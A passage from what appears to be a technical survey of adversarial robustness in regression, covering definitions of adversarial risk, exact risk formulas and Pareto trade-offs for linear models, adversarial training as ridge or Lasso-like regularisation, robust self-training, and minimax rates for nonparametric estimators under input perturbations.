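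The margin is harder to assess for real images. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study which suggests that CIFAR-10 lacks the margin at a radius of 0.1, about three times the usual one, but they do not say whether it has the margin at the usual radius. In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their labels, which suggests that the margin sometimes fails at the usual radius too.

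This definition works poorly for regression, because the adversary could use only those x′ with f(x′) = f(x). If f is a sloping line in one variable, the only such point is x itself, so no estimator would have any adversarial risk. With weight and horsepower as inputs, the adversary could raise one and lower the other so that the true average stayed the same, but it could not misstate the weight alone.

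Pang and colleagues' argument applies more directly to regression. They find it paradoxical that the true class probabilities do not minimise the usual adversarial risk, and SCORE removes this paradox. SCORE's counterpart in regression is the moving-target risk, which is zero for f. By this measure, f is both the most accurate and the most robust function for the stripes.

Neither definition removes the gap between clean and adversarial risk for an imperfect estimator. If f is constant, the moving-target risk equals the robust excess risk, so the estimator with ten narrow spikes still has a clean excess risk of 0.01 and a moving-target risk of 1. Suggala and colleagues construct a classifier whose error is within 2 percentage points of the lowest possible but whose adversarial risk, by their own definition, is at least 95%. The classifier gives tiny weights to many irrelevant features, and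 an adversary can shift all of these features slightly in the harmful direction without changing the true label. Adversarial training therefore still has a purpose, as they conclude.

A practical objection is that nobody observes f(x′), because a training pair contains an outcome only for the original input. If x′ lies where real inputs never occur, the data do not define an average outcome there. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate how the true class probabilities change with the input, but the estimates varied too much to be useful.

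They therefore minimise the upper bound in Theorem 1, which is the ordinary adversarial risk plus the constant. The constant does not depend on the network, so this amounts to ordinary adversarial training with a different loss, and the network still learns to give x′ the label of x. Their benchmark tests cannot show which definition is better either, because the tests are based on the assumption that the correct label stays the same within the perturbation set. They also accept that, even under their definition, a conflict can remain in practice when training data are limited.

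A more basic objection concerns what the prediction is for. Diochnos and colleagues, who prefer the error-region definition, explain that the goal under the corrupted-instance definition is to find the original input's true label from a corrupted version. If a car's recorded weight is falsified, the car itself is unchanged, so f(x) is the correct answer. If someone loads 100 pounds of luggage into the car, its fuel economy changes, so f(x′) is correct. Errors in weather observations are like the falsified weight, because the atmosphere develops from its actual state, not the measured one.

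Suggala et al. and Pang et al. are therefore right that the conflict disappears when the perturbation changes the object. When it changes only the record, the conflict in the striped example remains, because the defender still can't tell which stripe the input started in, however the risk is defined. Much of the theory of robust regression assumes that only the record changes, including Peng and Yang's results on how fast the risk can fall as the sample grows.

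## Linear regression, where both risks have exact formulas

For a linear model with normally distributed inputs, one can calculate exactly how much less accurate the most robust function is than the true one. If the adversary sees the outcome, the most robust function is less accurate at every positive radius. Otherwise, the true function is also the most robust until the radius becomes fairly large.

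### Deriving the formulas

Suppose the d inputs in X are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome is Y = θ₀ᵀX + ξ, where θ₀ is the list of true coefficients, θ₀ᵀX is the sum of each coefficient times its input, and the noise ξ is normal with variance σ². A statistician predicts Y with θᵀX, where the coefficients θ may differ from θ₀. The symbol ‖θ‖ denotes the Euclidean length of θ.

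An adversary who can move the input by a Euclidean distance r can add up to r‖θ‖ to the size of the existing error e, so the worst squared error is

(|e| + r‖θ‖)² = e² + 2r‖θ‖·|e| + r²‖θ‖².

An output-aware adversary works against the error e = (θ − θ₀)ᵀX − ξ. This is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is normal with mean 0 and variance s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖², which is also the clean risk. The average of e² is s². The average of |e| is s times the average absolute value of a standard normal variable Z, which follows from its density φ:

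E|Z| = 2∫₀^∞ zφ(z) dz = 2φ(0) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

This gives the formula of Javanmard and colleagues, apart from a rescaling by the number of coefficients:

output-aware risk = s² + 2√(2/π)·r‖θ‖s + r²‖θ‖².

For the robust excess risk, the error is (θ − θ₀)ᵀX, without the noise. Its standard deviation is t = ‖θ − θ₀‖, and the same calculation gives the formula of Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*:

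robust excess risk = t² + 2√(2/π)·r‖θ‖t + r²‖θ‖².

### Shrinking the true coefficients

Among all coefficient vectors of a given length, the one that points in the same direction as θ₀ is closest to θ₀ and has the lowest value of both risks. The most robust function therefore has coefficients cθ₀ for some number c. Raising c above 1 increases both the error and the adversary's influence, so c lies between 0 and 1.

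With ‖θ₀‖ = σ = 1 and r = 0.5, the risks are as follows:

| Coefficients | Clean risk | Output-aware risk | Robust excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₀ | 1 | 2.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.52θ₀ | 1.23 | 1.76 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Output-aware risk is lowest at c ≈ 0.52, which removes almost half of the model's slope. Even predicting zero for every input gives a slightly lower output-aware risk than using the true coefficients. Robust excess risk is lowest at the true coefficients, and multiplying them by 0.52 doubles it.

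The reason is the cross term. If we reduce c from 1 to 1 − h, for a small h, the adversary can move the prediction less, which lowers the robust excess risk by about 2r²h. But the smaller coefficients also create an error proportional to h, and the adversary can add to it, which raises the robust excess risk by about 2√(2/π)·rh. The increase is larger than the decrease whenever r is below √(2/π).

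An adversary that sees the outcome can add to the error that noise already causes. Shrinking the coefficients by a small amount h raises the standard deviation of the error only from 1 to about 1 + h²/2. This increase is proportional to h², while the reduction in the error the adversary can add is proportional to h. Some shrinkage therefore always lowers the output-aware risk, however small the radius.

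For the robust excess risk, c = 1 is optimal up to r = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, and c = 0 is optimal from r = √(π/2) ≈ 1.25. Between these radii, setting the derivative to zero gives

c = (1 − √(2/π)·r) / (1 − 2√(2/π)·r + r²).

Proposition 1 of Xing and colleagues gives the same two thresholds, and their formula for the optimum reduces to this c. For output-aware risk, again with ‖θ₀‖ = σ = 1, the corresponding calculation gives c = 0 for all r ≥ √π/2 ≈ 0.89.

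| Radius r | Best c, output-aware risk | Best c, robust excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

Output-aware risk has no lower threshold, which is an exception to Xing and colleagues' remark that the two risks have similar properties when the noise is normal. When θ₀ is known, their formulas show no harm to performance on clean data below a radius of 0.80, though the researchers present their theory as confirming that adversarial robustness causes such harm.

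A radius of 0.8 is small compared with the input but large compared with the spread of the predictions. With 10,000 input coordinates, the typical length of X is 100, so the adversary changes the input by less than 1% of its length. This shifts the prediction by 0.8 of its standard deviation, because the adversary puts the whole change in the only direction that affects the prediction.

### The Pareto curve

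A function lies on the Pareto curve if no other function improves one of its two risks without making the other worse. Javanmard and colleagues trace the curve by minimising a weighted sum of clean risk and output-aware risk for every weight. Each solution is again a multiple of θ₀. In their main example, which is equivalent to ‖θ₀‖ = σ = 1 and r = 0.5, the curve runs from the true coefficients, with a clean risk of 1 and an output-aware risk of 2.05, to the most robust ones, with risks of 1.23 and 1.76.

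The first steps along the curve lower output-aware risk substantially while raising clean risk only a little. At c = 0.8, clean risk has risen by 0.04, while output-aware risk has fallen to 1.85, about two thirds of the way to its minimum. Going from c = 0.6 to c = 0.52 raises clean risk by another 0.07 and lowers output-aware risk by less than 0.01.

Javanmard and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off, because no amount of data or computing power can remove it. But if we use the robust excess risk instead of output-aware risk, the whole curve shrinks to a single point, the true function. At r = 1 this measure also gives a trade-off, but a poor one, because halving the coefficients lowers the robust excess risk only from 1 to 0.90 and raises the clean excess risk from 0 to 0.25.

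### Other norms and unequal variances

*Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) extends the output-aware formula to correlated inputs with unequal variances and to attacks whose size is measured in other ways. In the general formula, s² is still the clean risk, and r‖θ‖ is replaced by the largest shift in the prediction that the adversary can cause. For example, if the adversary can change each input by up to r, this shift is r times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

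The exact optimum is harder to find in this setting, but minimizing the TRADES risk gives an output-aware risk at most 1.80 times the minimum. Let b be the largest shift. The output-aware risk is s² + 2√(2/π)·sb + b², and the TRADES risk with equal weights is s² + b². Since 2sb is at most s² + b², the output-aware risk is always between 1 and 1.80 times the TRADES risk, which implies the bound. Dohmatob and Scetbon prove this result with an unspecified constant, without mentioning TRADES.

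For Euclidean attacks, that function is the ridge regression solution with penalty r². In the example with r = 0.5, its coefficients are 0.8 times the true ones, and its output-aware risk is 1.85, only 5% above the minimum.

Unequal input variances can make the true function fragile even when the adversary does not see the outcome. Suppose there are 10,000 independent inputs, the k-th with variance 1/k², and every true coefficient is 1. Nearly all the variation in the outcome comes from the first few inputs, but the adversary can use all 10,000 coefficients. With a Euclidean radius of 0.01, less than 1% of the typical length of X, it can shift the true function's prediction by 1, so the function's robust excess risk is 1. Setting all but the first 100 coefficients to zero reduces the robust excess risk to 0.036 and raises the clean excess risk only from 0 to 0.01.

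By Proposition 1 of Xing and colleagues, the true function stops being optimal at a radius of about 0.00014 here, compared with 0.80 for equal variances. They also show that the most robust coefficients always have the form of a ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients most in the directions where the inputs vary least.

Dohmatob and Scetbon find a sharp transition in models of this kind when the variance of the kth input falls like a power of k, faster than 1/k, and its squared coefficient falls like 1/kᵃ. If a is greater than 1, ‖θ₀‖ stays bounded as the number of inputs grows, and the true function is within a constant factor of the most robust one. If a is 1 or less, ‖θ₀‖ grows without limit, and every sufficiently accurate model is fragile at some small radius where a less accurate model is robust. More data does not help ordinary least squares in this case, because its estimates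 converge to the fragile true function. Simulations with 10,000 inputs agreed with this prediction.

With a different norm, the true function can be fragile even if all inputs have variance 1. Suppose there are a million inputs, the k-th coefficient is 1/k, and the adversary can change every input by up to 0.05. The coefficients add up to 14.4, so the true function's prediction can move by 0.72, and its robust excess risk is 0.52. Keeping only the first 100 coefficients reduces the robust excess risk to 0.12 and again gives a clean excess risk of 0.01. Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that the gap persists as the number of inputs d grows, if the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/log d.

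They also define a "free lunch" threshold for the clean excess risk. Models that are allowed at least this much clean excess risk can match the best possible robustness, up to a constant factor. Only requiring a lower clean excess risk can force a substantial loss of robustness.

### Training on limited data

In practice θ₀ is unknown, and shrinkage also counteracts noise in the training data. When n is k times d and both are large, ordinary least squares has a clean excess risk of about σ²/(k − 1). If we multiply its coefficients by c, this becomes

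(1 − c)²‖θ₀‖² + c²σ²/(k − 1).

The same amount of shrinkage can improve accuracy when data are scarce and reduce it when data are plentiful. When ‖θ₀‖ = σ = 1 and there are twice as many observations as coefficients, shrinking by the factor of 0.52 from the example above halves the clean excess risk, from 1 to 0.50. With ten times as many observations as coefficients, it raises the risk from 0.11 to 0.26.

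Javanmard and colleagues find the same pattern for adversarial training, although it does not simply multiply the least-squares coefficients by a constant. They calculate its risks exactly in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. When there are fewer observations than coefficients, training with a small or moderate radius lowers the clean risk, and the improvement is steeper as n approaches d. The benefit fades as n grows further. At ten observations per coefficient, the clean risk is almost flat at small training radii and rises at larger ones.

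They also plot clean risk against the number of coefficients per observation. With ordinary training, clean risk peaks when there are as many coefficients as observations, which is when a linear model can first fit the training data exactly. Adversarial training with a larger radius moves this peak towards models with more coefficients.

As the number of observations per coefficient increases, the risks of adversarial training approach the Pareto curve, and varying the training radius can reach any point on it. The training radius need not equal the radius of the expected attack. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* reports experiments in which the training radius that gave the lowest error under attack sometimes differed from the attack radius.

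### Adversarial training as regularisation

The training loss for linear functions shows why adversarial training shrinks coefficients. For Euclidean perturbations, expanding the average of (|Yᵢ − θᵀXᵢ| + r‖θ‖)² gives

mean squared residual + 2r‖θ‖ × mean absolute residual + r²‖θ‖².

The last term is the ridge penalty. The middle term also penalises large coefficients, and its weight increases with the residuals. If the adversary can instead change every input by up to r, the sum of the absolute coefficients replaces ‖θ‖. This sum is the penalty in the Lasso, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

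*Regularization properties* compared these methods on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten input variables. As the penalty or radius varied, the coefficients from adversarial training and the Lasso followed almost indistinguishable paths. The Euclidean version closely resembled ridge regression. Unlike ridge regression, however, adversarial training sets all coefficients to exactly zero once the radius reaches a threshold calculable from the data. If there are more coefficients than observations, it also fits the training data exactly below a certain radius, which ridge regression does only in the limit of no penalty.

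To guarantee a low error, the Lasso needs a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, which is usually unknown. The middle term makes adversarial training adjust to the noise automatically, because noisier data produce larger residuals and so a heavier penalty. The radius can then be a constant times √(log d / n), whatever the noise level. Stefansson and colleagues show that the same property holds for training against adversaries limited by a Wasserstein distance of order 2 or more. Order 2 corresponds to the square-root Lasso, a variant designed to work without knowledge of the noise, and infinite order corresponds to adversarial training.

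For every method in the family, the average squared distance between the estimated and true functions at the training inputs falls at least as fast as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. It falls like 1/n if few true coefficients are nonzero and the inputs are not too strongly correlated. The order hardly affects these bounds. Stefansson and colleagues leave open whether the order can greatly affect the actual error in some problems.

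These guarantees concern clean error and require the training radius to decrease as the sample grows. A defender who expects attacks of a fixed size has to keep the radius fixed, and the coefficients then remain shrunk even with unlimited data.

The exact risk formula shows how much shrinkage remains. For independent inputs with variance 1, setting the derivative of the output-aware risk to zero gives θ = θ₀/(1 + λ), with

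λ = (r² + √(2/π)·rs/‖θ‖) / (1 + √(2/π)·r‖θ‖/s).

This is ridge regression with a penalty that depends on the solution. At r = 0.5 in the example above, λ is 0.93, almost four times the r² that TRADES would use.

Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, finds a similar penalty during training by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the coefficients after each new observation. With many inputs, the adversarial risk evolves, up to constant factors, as if training used ordinary squared error with a changing ridge penalty and learning rate. Both depend on the ratio of ‖θ‖ to the root-mean-square error, as λ does in the formula. If this ratio stabilizes, the coefficients converge to a ridge solution. However, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the optimum, even without noise in the outcomes.

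### Kernel regression

The same approach works for kernel regression, which fits curved functions by turning each input into a long, possibly infinite, list of features and fitting a linear function of them. The norm ‖f‖ measures the complexity of a function f and is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Finding the worst perturbation of the original input is difficult, so *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary perturb the features instead. The worst squared error is then (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)², where δ is the perturbation radius in feature space.

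This adversary is at least as strong as one whose changes to the input move the features by at most δ. For a Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²), for example, δ = 0.1 covers all input changes up to a distance of about 0.07. The training error under feature perturbations is therefore an upper bound on the training error under such input perturbations. Solving a series of weighted ridge regressions can minimise this bound.

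Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on the Abalone data, where the task is to predict the age of shellfish from physical measurements. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average:

| Training method | No attack | Euclidean attack, 0.1 | Attack on every input, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Input perturbations, Euclidean | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
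| Feature perturbations, default radius | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature perturbations, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The default radius, which is proportional to 1/√n, improved robustness without measurably reducing clean accuracy. A larger radius gave more protection against the strongest attack but reduced clean accuracy by a third. As on the Pareto curve, the first gains in robustness came with the smallest loss of clean accuracy.

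Surprisingly, training on input perturbations barely improved on ridge regression, even against the type of attack it was meant to resist. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that their feature-based problem is easier to optimise. If so, the comparison reflects how hard it is to train against input perturbations as much as the merits of the two objectives.

### Using unlabelled data

Adversarial training can also reduce clean accuracy when the true function is perfectly robust. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression without noise, where perturbations never change the true outcome. The true function has no error with or without an attack, so any conflict between clean and adversarial risk must come from limited data.

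They illustrate this with three inputs and a single training point. The true coefficients are (1, 0, 1), and the training point is (0, 0, 1), with outcome 1. Many linear functions fit this point, and the one with the smallest coefficients is (0, 0, 1). When the perturbed point (1, 1, 0), whose outcome is also 1, is added, the smallest coefficients that fit both points are (0.5, 0.5, 1), because the method divides the weight equally between the first two inputs.

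Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0, and the first has variance 1 and the second variance 9. Before the extra point is added, only the first coefficient is wrong, and the clean risk is 1. Afterwards, each coefficient has a squared error of 0.25, so the clean risk is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. The extra point is correct, but adding it introduces an error in the coefficient of the input that varies most. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that such an increase cannot happen if all inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

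Unlabelled data, meaning inputs without recorded outcomes, can prevent the damage because they show how much each input varies. The method, robust self-training, first fits an ordinary model and uses it to predict outcomes for the unlabelled inputs. Among the models that fit the labelled data and give the same prediction throughout every perturbation set, it then chooses the one whose predictions on the unlabelled inputs are closest to the first model's.

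In the example, let the adversary move any input along the direction (1, 1, −1), which leaves the true outcome unchanged. The second model must then have a third coefficient of 1, and its first two must add up to 1. To stay as close as possible to the first model, it minimises θ₁² + 9θ₂², so its coefficients are (0.9, 0.1, 1). Its clean risk is 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 9 = 0.1, a tenth of the ordinary model's, and the adversary cannot increase it.

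Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model's clean risk is never higher than the first model's, and its robust risk equals its clean risk. The trade-off that Javanmard and colleagues describe remains, because their adversary can move the input in every direction and so change the true function's prediction unless all the coefficients are zero.

Unlabelled inputs can still help in that setting. The most robust coefficients may depend on the covariance matrix of the inputs as well as on θ₀. Xing and colleagues prove that estimates of these coefficients can therefore contain error even without noise, when ordinary least squares recovers θ₀ exactly. For some fixed radius, the worst-case squared error is at least of order d‖θ₀‖²/n. They propose estimating θ₀ and the covariance matrix separately and putting both into the ridge formula, so unlabelled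 inputs can improve the covariance estimate.

Raghunathan and colleagues also tried robust self-training on CIFAR-10 image classifiers, with 500,000 unlabelled images. Adding it to TRADES raised clean accuracy from 84.0% to 89.7% and accuracy under a 20-step attack from 55.4% to 63.1%. An undefended network reached 95.2% on clean images, so about half of the loss in clean accuracy remained. The linear theory suggests that both accuracies should improve, but it does not cover neural networks or classification. In separate experiments without the unlabelled images, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the number of labelled images grew, which is further evidence that part of the conflict between the two accuracies comes from limited data.

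## The smallest robust error any estimator can guarantee

In linear regression, the statistician knows the form of f and only has to estimate its coefficients. Nonparametric regression assumes only that f is reasonably smooth. For this setting, Peng and Yang found the smallest robust excess risk that any estimator can guarantee under squared loss, given n training pairs and an adversary with radius r. Up to constant factors, it is the error without an adversary plus a power of r.

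### Minimax rates and Hölder smoothness

No estimator is best for every f. For example, no estimator can beat one that always predicts 7 when f equals 7 everywhere. Statisticians therefore judge an estimator by its largest expected error over a class of functions. The minimax risk is the smallest that any estimator can make this largest error, and the minimax rate is how fast the minimax risk falls as n grows, ignoring constant factors. Under attack, the guarantee must hold for both the worst f in the class and the worst input near X, which the adversary picks.

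Peng and Yang use Hölder classes, in which a number β measures smoothness. For β up to 1, the condition is

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ C‖x − z‖^β for all inputs x and z.

If β = 1, the slope of f is at most C. If β = 1/2, f can change by as much as C times the square root of the distance, so a step of 0.01 can change it by 0.1C. For β above 1, f must have bounded derivatives up to order k, the largest whole number below β, and the k-th derivatives must satisfy the condition with exponent β − k. If β = 2, for example, the slope changes by at most a constant times the distance.

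For a fixed number d of inputs, the minimax robust excess risk is of order

r^(2 min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

The first term is the error that the attack adds, and it does not shrink as n grows. The second is the classical rate for clean data. This two-term rate holds for any perturbation set that lets the adversary move nearly every input by an amount proportional to r along at least one fixed direction.

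### The critical radius

The attack begins to dominate at the radius where the two terms are equal. With n = 1,000 and one input, and with all constants set to 1, the terms are as follows:

| Smoothness β | Clean term | Attack term at r = 0.2 | Critical radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.20 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.04 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.046 |

At β = 1 and r = 0.2, the attack term is four times the clean term. At r = 0.05, the attack term would be 0.0025, a quarter of the clean term, and the adversary would not change the order of the error.

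The critical radius rises until β reaches 1 and then falls. Up to β = 1, extra smoothness limits how far f can change within the radius, which reduces the attack term more than the clean term. Beyond β = 1, more smoothness no longer reduces the attack term, because even a very smooth function can have a slope. The clean term keeps falling, so a weaker attack is enough to make the attack term larger. Smoother functions are still no harder to defend. At r = 0.08, the two terms add up to 0.016 for β = 1 and 0.010 for β = 2.

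More data also lowers the critical radius. For β = 1 and one input, an attack of radius 0.05 dominates the error once there are more than 8,000 observations, and collecting more data then brings little improvement. These figures only illustrate orders of magnitude, since the real constants depend on the noise, the steepness of f and the distribution of the inputs.

### An estimator that reaches the rate

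The upper bound starts from the inequality given earlier, by which the robust excess risk is at most twice the sum of two averages: the estimator's largest squared error near X and the largest squared change in f itself. The smoothness condition limits the squared change in f to a constant times r^(2 min(1, β)). A low clean risk does not control the estimator's largest error near X, as the estimators with narrow spikes showed, so Peng and Yang construct an estimator whose errors cannot vary so abruptly. It has a bandwidth h and works in three steps:

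1. Divide the input space, a cube with sides of length 1, into equal cells with sides of about h.
2. For each cell, fit a polynomial by weighted least squares to the training points within h of the cell's centre. If these points barely determine the polynomial, add a small regularisation term that stabilises the fit.
3. Use that polynomial for every prediction in the cell.

With a larger h, the estimator averages over more data but fits f less closely. The squared approximation error is of order h^(2β), and the variance due to noise is of order 1/(nh^d). These two terms balance at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), the usual choice for clean data. Peng and Yang use this bandwidth or r, whichever is larger. An adversary can then reach only a few cells from any input. It therefore chooses among only a few polynomials, and the largest error nearby is of the same order as a typical one. If the cells were much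 smaller than r, it could search many separately fitted polynomials for the one with the largest error.

For β = 1, with the same 1,000 observations, the usual bandwidth and the critical radius are both 0.1, so the attack starts to matter when it can move an input beyond the neighbourhood over which the estimator already averages. For β = 2, the usual bandwidth is 0.25 but the critical radius is 0.063. When r is between these two values, the attack dominates the error, although the best bandwidth for clean data needs no change.

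### Why no estimator can do better

The clean term is a lower bound because the robust excess risk is never below the clean excess risk. For the attack term, Peng and Yang choose a function f that varies within the adversary's reach, and prove that any function close to it in average squared distance must vary by a similar amount. The adversary can therefore exploit the variation of an estimator close to f, while an estimator much flatter than f has a large clean error. In both cases, the robust excess risk is of order r^(2 min(1, β)).

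For β up to 1, the proof uses a function f shaped like a row of teeth. Each tooth is 8r wide and has a flat bottom, a rise, a flat top and a fall, each of width 2r. The flat parts matter because an estimator could cut off sharp points with almost no increase in average error. For β above 1, such small teeth would bend too sharply, so f is a single smooth ramp across the whole interval. Adding small bumps to f = 0, as proofs for clean data often do, would not work here because a flat estimator would be close to all of those functions and also robust.

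Suppose the teeth have straight sides with slope 1, so that their height is 2r, and the inputs are uniform over a whole number of teeth. The risks of three possible estimators are:

| Estimator | Clean excess risk | Robust excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| f itself | 0 | 0.67r² |
| Same teeth, half the height, centred at mid-height | 0.17r² | 0.58r² |
| Constant at mid-height | 0.67r² | 0.67r² |

The pairing argument used for the straight line also shows that no function has a robust excess risk below r²/3 here, even if the defender knows f. The attack term would therefore remain even with unlimited data.

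### The largest error over all inputs

In their earlier paper, Peng and Yang derived the corresponding rate for the largest absolute error over all inputs, which is

(log n / n)^(β/(2β+d)) + r^min(1, β).

The logarithm appears because the error must be small everywhere at once. With n = 1,000, β = 1 and one input, the first term is 0.19, compared with 0.10 for the root-mean-square error. The critical radius rises by the same factor.

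The proof covers any class of functions and uses a plug-in estimator, which first fits a function to the data without regard to the adversary and then applies the earlier halfway rule to the fitted function instead of f. Its worst robust error is at most the worst ordinary error of the first fit plus the smallest loss that a defender who knew f could achieve. No estimator can guarantee a robust error below the larger of the best ordinary error and this unavoidable loss. Their sum is at most twice the larger one, so the upper and lower bounds have the same order.

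Peng and Yang tested this method on simulated data with two inputs. In one comparison with 200 observations, it reduced the adversarial error of ordinary local linear regression from 0.0273 to 0.0221. Adding a ridge penalty of r² to each local fit reduced it only to 0.0271. They explain that the penalty limits the slope of each fit but not the differences between neighbouring fits, which the adversary can also exploit.

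The direction of the attack matters if f is smoother in some inputs than in others. Suppose f has smoothness 1 in the first input and 1/2 in the second. A shift of up to 0.01 in the first input adds an error of order 0.01, and the same shift in the second adds an error of order 0.1.

Squaring the rate for the largest error gives an upper bound for squared loss, but with an extra logarithm. Peng and Yang left open whether this bound was optimal, and their later paper showed that the logarithm is unnecessary.

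### When β and r are unknown

In practice the statistician rarely knows the smoothness of f or the strength of future attacks. Peng and Yang therefore choose the bandwidth from the data by Lepski's method, separately for each small region of inputs. The method compares fits with many bandwidths and selects the largest one whose fit agrees with the fits at all smaller bandwidths, up to the differences that noise would produce. The guaranteed robust excess risk is then of order

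r^(2 min(1, β)) + (n / log n)^(−2β/(2β+d)).

With the same 1,000 observations and β = 1, the second term rises from 0.010 to 0.036. Other adaptive methods avoid this loss on clean data, but Peng and Yang leave open whether any method can avoid it under attack.

This estimator does not use r, yet the bound holds at every radius, including zero. A single estimator can therefore come within a logarithmic factor of the best guaranteed rate for clean inputs and for attacks of every strength. Widening the bandwidth to r is not essential, although Peng and Yang describe the adjusted bandwidth as crucial, because when r is large enough to warrant a wider bandwidth, the variation of f already accounts for most of the bound.

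For Hölder classes, then, accuracy and robustness conflict at most in constant and logarithmic factors. The teeth are an example, since halving their height lowers the robust excess risk by an eighth but makes the clean predictions worse. The earlier stripes produce a much larger conflict, but they do not belong to a fixed Hölder class when r is small, because functions in such a class cannot change from +1 to −1 over so short a distance.

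Unlike in regression, there are radii at which a classifier with the best clean rate cannot also have the best adversarial rate, as Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) found in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. Moving an input across the decision boundary causes a full error, however short the move. If the probability of a label passes through one half at a steady slope, the inputs within r of the boundary are a share of order r, so the attack term is of order r instead of r². At r = 0.01, the difference is a factor of 100. Their rate-optimal classifier also needs more smoothing, with a bandwidth of at least order r^(1/(β+1)), whereas regression uses r.

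### Sobolev spaces and unbounded functions

Hou and colleagues extended the theory from Hölder classes to Sobolev spaces, which limit the average squared size of a function's derivatives instead of their largest size. A function in such a space can be very steep in a small region. If s is the number of derivatives, which can be fractional, the minimax rate has the same form:

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

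When s is greater than d/2, every function in the space is bounded and continuous, and a modified kernel ridge regression achieves this rate. When s is d/2 or less, the space also contains functions with infinitely high peaks. In that case, Hou and colleagues remove from the estimate all oscillations with frequencies above about 1/r, so that its predictions change little within the adversary's reach.

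This step requires knowing r, and they prove that every estimator needs this knowledge when s ≤ d/2. In their counterexample, f behaves like log(−log‖x − x₀‖) near a point x₀, where it rises to infinity. An estimator designed without knowing r would have to perform well for arbitrarily small radii, so it would have to converge to f. Its predictions near x₀ would then increase without limit as the sample grew. An adversary with any fixed radius could reach these predictions from a whole region of inputs, so the robust excess risk would go to infinity, which an estimator designed for a known r can avoid by cutting off the peak.

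The impossibility concerns very large samples. The double logarithm is only 2.6 at a distance of 10⁻⁶ from x₀ and only 5.4 at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so such a peak would cause little harm at any realistic sample size. However, the condition s ≤ d/2 covers many functions when there are many inputs. With ten inputs, a function needs more than five derivatives to fall outside it.

If r is known and s is not, Hou and colleagues can choose the amount of smoothing from the data. Their bound then exceeds the optimal rate by a factor of (log n)⁵, which is about 16,000 at n = 1,000. The bound shows that adaptation is possible in principle but gives little information about the error in samples of that size.

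### Does adversarial training reach these rates?

The local polynomial estimator trains only on clean inputs. Hou and colleagues prove that very wide neural networks can also reach the optimal rate without adversarial training, if s > d/2 and training stops early enough. Peng and Yang leave open whether adversarial training reaches this rate.

The guarantees for training against a worst case are weaker. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained against small shifts of the whole data distribution, which includes adversarial training as a special case. For least squares, the paper's rate is n^(−2β/(2d+5β)), up to a logarithm, which is also the first term of the earlier upper bound for adversarially trained networks. With n = 1,000, β = 1 and one input variable, this is 0.14, compared with 0.01 for the optimal clean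 rate.

Noise gives a reason to doubt that ordinary adversarial training is optimal when it uses the same radius as the attack. Let X be uniform on an interval of length 1, and let f rise to a peak and fall again, with a slope of 1 on either side. Let the noise be +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a function whose predictions within A(x) have midpoint m(x) and half-width h(x), with m(x) within 1 of f(x), the expected training loss at x is

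1 + (m(x) − f(x))² + 2h(x) + h(x)².

The term 2h(x) comes from the noise and is smaller for flatter functions. Levelling off the top of the peak to a depth of δ reduces this term by about 4rδ in total and adds a squared error of about 2δ³/3. The net effect is lowest at δ = √(2r), which adds about 1.9r^1.5 to the clean excess risk. At r = 0.01 this is 0.0019, while the true function has a robust excess risk of 0.0001. Unlimited data would not remove the error, and as r shrinks it falls more slowly than the optimal r². A smaller training radius would reduce it.

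Imaizumi's proof that ordinary adversarial training can fail to recover f applies to a fixed radius, at which the minimax robust risk does not converge to zero either, so it leaves the question open. His corrected version of adversarial training replaces the outcome with a preliminary estimate at x′. The resulting network's largest squared error over all inputs falls like n^(−2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate for that error. The inequality that splits the robust excess risk implies that the network also reaches Peng and Yang's rate, up to logarithms, for attacks of any radius.

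But the preliminary estimate must already converge at this rate over all inputs. For β up to 1, an average over nearby training points achieves this. Imaizumi's theorem therefore shows that the network can match the rate of the estimate it learns from, not that adversarial training improves on it. The constants can also be large, because the bound multiplies the preliminary estimate's squared error by the training radius to the power −2d. With three input dimensions and a training radius of 0.1, this factor is a million.

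### What the assumptions exclude

Peng and Yang assume that the inputs have a bounded density that is nowhere close to zero on the cube, and that the adversary cannot move them outside it. Every perturbed input therefore has training data nearby once the sample is large enough. Photographs do not satisfy the density assumption, since almost all combinations of pixel values look like random noise. An adversary can move a photograph to a point where no real images occur, and the theory gives no guarantee there. The theorems also assume that large noise values are rare and that no one has tampered with the training data.

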